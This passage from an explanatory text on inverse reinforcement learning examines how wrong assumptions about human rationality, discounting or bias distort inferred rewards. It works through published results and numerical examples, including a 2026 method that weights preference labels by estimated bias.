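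| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

With four equally likely rewards, a log loss of 1.386 means the observer has learned nothing, and 0.693 corresponds to narrowing the four down to two. The driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the other cars under every reward. The short-sighted drivers leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed and merge otherwise, so their behaviour reveals something about their reward. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

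### Confident and wrong

These gains disappear if the observer doesn't know about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume the Boltzmann rule with β = 10 for everyone, the results were sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

One of the paper's examples has a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. Suppose the observer starts with two equally probable candidate reward functions. In the true one, the far reward is worth 3 more than the near one, and in the other they are worth the same. A short-sighted person goes to the near reward. If we ignore discounting, the Boltzmann rule with β = 10 gives this choice a probability of about 10⁻¹³ under the true function and one half under the other. After a single choice, the observer is practically certain of the wrong function, and the log loss has risen from 0.69 to about 29.

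A roughly correct model prevents much of this damage. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong did better than one who assumed the Boltzmann rule. So did an observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness (a low discount factor) for another (a fixed planning horizon). To learn more from biased behaviour than from perfect behaviour, an observer still needs a precise model.

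The comparison makes the Boltzmann rule look somewhat worse than it is, because β = 10 assumes that people rarely make mistakes. With β = 0.5, the observer in the example would still give the true reward a probability of 27%. Some of the harm therefore comes from overestimating how reliable people are.

### A tiny error with a huge effect

The wrong models in those tests were often far from correct. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model is safe. They measured the model's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

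The first result is that even a slightly wrong model of the human can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. If actions can vary continuously, this can happen with any recorded dataset and any assumed model. However small the limit on the model's error, there is a possible person who stays within it in every state and under every reward, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

A thermostat shows how the construction works. Suppose someone sets it to 24.37 degrees, and the observer assumes that people choose settings close to the temperature they like. The observer infers that this person likes about 24 degrees. But the person likes 16, and follows the assumed model except for one quirk. When they like 16, they are a million times as likely as the model predicts to choose a setting within half a billionth of a degree of 24.37. If the model's probability density there is 0.001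 per degree, the quirk affects about one choice in a million, and the divergence is only about 0.00001. Yet someone who likes 16 is far more likely to choose the recorded setting than someone with any other preference, so an observer with the correct model would infer 16.

The construction depends on placing the quirk exactly where the recorded action fell, so another recording of the same person would almost certainly miss the quirk. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice.

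### When the error stays proportionate

The second result rules out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward weights change, at a rate of at least some constant c. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2D/c, where D is the average divergence in the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing average log-likelihoods. Under the true reward, the assumed model's average log-likelihood is exactly D below that of the person's real choice probabilities. No reward can make the model predict better than those probabilities, so the best-fitting reward beats the true one by at most D. Because of the curvature, if the true reward is at distance d from the best-fitting one, its average log-likelihood is at least cd²/2 lower, so cd²/2 ≤ D.

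Suppose the commuter's reward for the park path is 1.39 higher than for the other route. Under the model, they would take the park path on 80% of evenings, but a habit that the model leaves out lowers this to 75%. The observer infers a gap of ln 3, or 1.10, so the error is 0.29. The divergence is 0.0074. If the observer considers only gaps between −3 and 3, c is 0.045 and the bound on the error is 0.57, about twice the actual error. If the observer considers gaps between −10 and 10, c falls to 0.000045 and the bound rises to 18, which is too large to be useful. The likelihood is nearly flat where one route is almost certain, so the guarantee depends on how tightly the observer limits the size of the reward.

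The condition can also fail outright. It requires, roughly, that an action which becomes less attractive as a weight rises doesn't become attractive again as the weight rises further. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is best when the weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The earlier two-room example, in which a middling reward fitted worse than the rewards on either side of it, also breaks the condition.

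They also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases. For a wrong discount factor, the limit is proportional to the size of the mistake but can be very large. In their test grids, which have five actions, rewards up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the limit would be about 670 for a person who used 0.97 instead.

The experiments were much more encouraging. In three grids, simulated people could head for a goal of unknown value or settle for a closer square worth 1. Some underestimated how often their moves would slip, and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the observer had to infer the pad's position from how the pilot flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engines' power, and others had not finished learning to fly. In all these tests, a small divergence led to only a small error in the inferred reward.

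In the last test, ten people played a simplified version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated its behaviour as the true human policy. The observer's model mixed this policy with a nearly perfect pilot's, and the inferred position became more accurate as the human share increased. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the better models contained the policy the observer was trying to model. It shows that moving directly towards the right model helps, but a real observer wouldn't know which direction that was.

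### Which mistakes the method tolerates

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general definition of robustness to assuming the wrong rule for a person's behaviour. Let f be the rule the observer assumes and g the rule the person follows, each of which turns a reward into a policy. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward R₁ that explains the person's behaviour, so f(R₁) = g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward. The assumed rule is ε-robust to this mistake if R₁ and R₂ are always within a distance ε of each other. Three further conditions exclude special cases. For example, the inferred reward must also be within ε of the true one when the assumed rule is correct, and the person must never behave in a way that the assumed rule makes impossible.

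The definition needs a sensible measure of distance between rewards. Ordinary numerical distance is misleading, since rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action are close but lead to opposite behaviour, while rewards of 1 and 1,000 are far apart but lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate use a measure called STARC, which first replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward among an action's possible results. It then scales both to length one and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

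A wrong β does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking of policies the same. This holds for the Boltzmann rule with either optimal or soft Q-values. If the model instead assumes perfect choice, no mistake is guaranteed to cause only a small error.

If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, however small the mistake, the guaranteed distance can't be below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two standardised rewards. The heater from the previous section shows why. With its owner's γ of 0.9, running it is worth 0.8 more than leaving it off. An observer who believes γ is 0.91 will accept any of these rewards.

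| Reward for warmth | Reward for running the heater | Advantage of running it if γ = 0.91 | Advantage if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.02 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 100 | −90.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 1,000 | −909.2 | 0.8 | −9.2 |

All three reward functions fit the behaviour perfectly under the observer's assumption. With the owner's real discount factor, the first is almost right, but under the other two the best policy is to leave the heater off. The large rewards for warmth and the large costs of heating nearly cancel at γ = 0.91, so a small change in γ is enough to make one outweigh the other.

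Wrong beliefs about the environment cause the same problem. In the earlier gamble on a fair coin, behaviour revealed only that the average reward was 0. An observer who thinks the chance of winning is 51% could infer rewards of −490 for winning and 510 for losing, which average 0 at those odds. With a fair coin, those rewards average 10, so a machine that used them would always gamble.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no rule whose choice probabilities change smoothly with the reward can tolerate arbitrary small changes in behaviour. Suppose the heater is better than nothing by 0.001, so its owner runs it on 50.025% of evenings. A drop to 49.975% would reverse the inferred preference. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification*, they acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which few people are likely to have, and consider requiring a minimum size. A minimum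 size wouldn't be enough by itself, since the theorem also applies when all the candidate rewards have the same size. A large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour, so the minimum would have to apply to what remains once the shaping is removed.

### Where the theorems and the experiments conflict

According to Hong and colleagues' bounds, a small enough error in the discount factor or the dynamics causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that such an error, however small, can cause a large error in the reward. Both results can be true because they cover different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues limit the size of the rewards and assume that a single reward fits best. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, including all those that differ only by shaping, and object that a unique best fit is rare in practice.

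In the heater example, the size of the error depends on what the observer knows. If the observer knows that running the heater costs exactly 1 and infers only the value of warmth, mistaking 0.9 for 0.91 gives an estimate of 1.98 instead of 2. If the observer knows neither number, but the value of warmth must be between −5 and 5, the mistake changes the advantage of running the heater by at most 0.05. The large errors in the table appear only when the observer allows enormous rewards that almost cancel.

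In all of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer inferred a single number. The experiments are good evidence that common biases do limited damage when a short list of known features describes the reward. They provide little evidence about a neural network, or a reward with a separate number for every state and action, where shaping can hide large errors. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer with no such restrictions can't rule out a large error, but they don't show how often one would occur. They suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward has to be among those that remain.

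Neither approach shows how well a machine would perform in a new environment. Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward rather than losses in performance because, for almost any small error, someone could design an environment that magnifies its effect.

### Why a low β is the safer guess

A wrong β is harmless in Skalse and Abate's analysis because they assume unlimited data and candidate rewards of every size, so the reward can shrink or grow to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues, who warn of "dire effects" from overestimating β, gave their observer a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards and only five pieces of feedback. As with the apple and the cake, the assumed β matters when the size of some rewards is fixed.

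For example, suppose a person makes five choices, each between two options, and picks the better option four times. The true reward for the better option is always 3 higher than for the other. The only other candidate reward function gives both options the same value. The table shows how strongly the five choices favour the true reward.

| Assumed β | Likelihood of the true reward, relative to the other |
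|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.00001 |

The value that best fits four correct choices out of five is about 0.46. An observer who assumes less than a quarter of that value learns slowly but still favours the true reward. An observer who assumes about four times that value judges the true reward to be 13 times less likely than the other, because a single mistake then outweighs four correct choices.

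Ghosal and colleagues also argue that assuming a low β does no harm if the person is perfect, since the true reward would then be a maximum-likelihood estimate under any β. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. Once it is included, any candidate reward that favours the chosen option more strongly than the true reward does will fit better. The practical advice still holds in the simplest case, where there are two options, because the best-fitting reward still favours the right one.

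In the simulations, the observer first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback on known rewards, then used this estimate to infer an unknown reward. When people chose very noisily, this worked much better than assuming β = 1 and almost as well as knowing the real β.

Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, although neither bias is really random noise. It didn't help with optimists, because their best-fitting β changed from one reward to another, so a value measured on known rewards didn't carry over well to others. At some strengths of optimism, no reward made the Boltzmann rule fit. With extremely short-sighted people, the rule fitted well, but it did so under nearly every candidate reward, so the observer couldn't tell which was true.

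In their user study, seven people aged 21 to 58 pursued five assigned rewards by steering through a grid and by choosing between pairs of paths. Steering was difficult because moves could slip. For each reward, the researchers estimated β from the data on the other four. This improved the results for steering but made no clear difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

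The largest benefit came when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. With β = 1 for both, it treated people's steering and comparisons as equally reliable, although their steering was much less reliable. In simulations, even when both had the same β, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β. A noisy demonstrator can take many uninformative paths, most of which a well-chosen pair excludes.

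The study is too small to show how much fitting β would help in general. It also relies on people adopting a reward that someone else gives them, which is easier in a grid than in ordinary life.

### A different β for each choice

People choose more carefully in some places than in others. Suppose the commuter faces two choices, and in each the better street's reward is higher by 1. At a quiet corner β is 2, so they choose correctly 88% of the time, and at a noisy one β is 0.5, so they choose correctly 62% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 at both corners will infer reward gaps of 2 and 0.5. The observer will recommend the right street at each corner but think the first choice matters four times as much as the second.

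Skalse and Abate prove a general result that covers this case. If the person takes the best action more often than any other in every state, an observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule with optimal Q-values will infer a reward with the correct optimal policy. The observer could also find that policy by copying the most common action in each state. The inferred reward is guaranteed to rank all other policies correctly only if the person's real β is the same in every state.

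Several researchers have therefore allowed β to vary. Horter and colleagues describe work from 2024 by Singhal and others that adjusts β to the difficulty of each comparison, using signals such as how long a person takes or a model's own estimate. Other methods give each annotator a separate β. In their own 2026 method for training language models, Horter and colleagues adjust it according to the answer that the person chose. A language model estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

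β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05.

Suppose four people compare the same two answers, and three fall for a fallacy and choose the wrong one. If all four have the same β, the fitted reward favours the wrong answer. It favours the right one only if the fourth person's β is more than three times that of the others. In this example it is about 20 times as large, so the judge's opinion overrides the majority. Setting β by the choice rather than the question matters here, because a low β for every answer to a tricky question would also discount the person who got it right.

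In tests where biased choices outnumbered sound ones three to one, the resulting models preferred unbiased answers more often than models trained in the usual way, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But the researchers generated the biased choices themselves, from questions designed to provoke known fallacies. They also needed about 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and correct the cases where the judge was consistently wrong.

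The method depends on the judge knowing what counts as a bias. That is fairly clear when someone says two events together are more probable than one of them alone. It is much less clear when someone prefers a small reward now to a larger one later, since they might be making a mistake or just be impatient.
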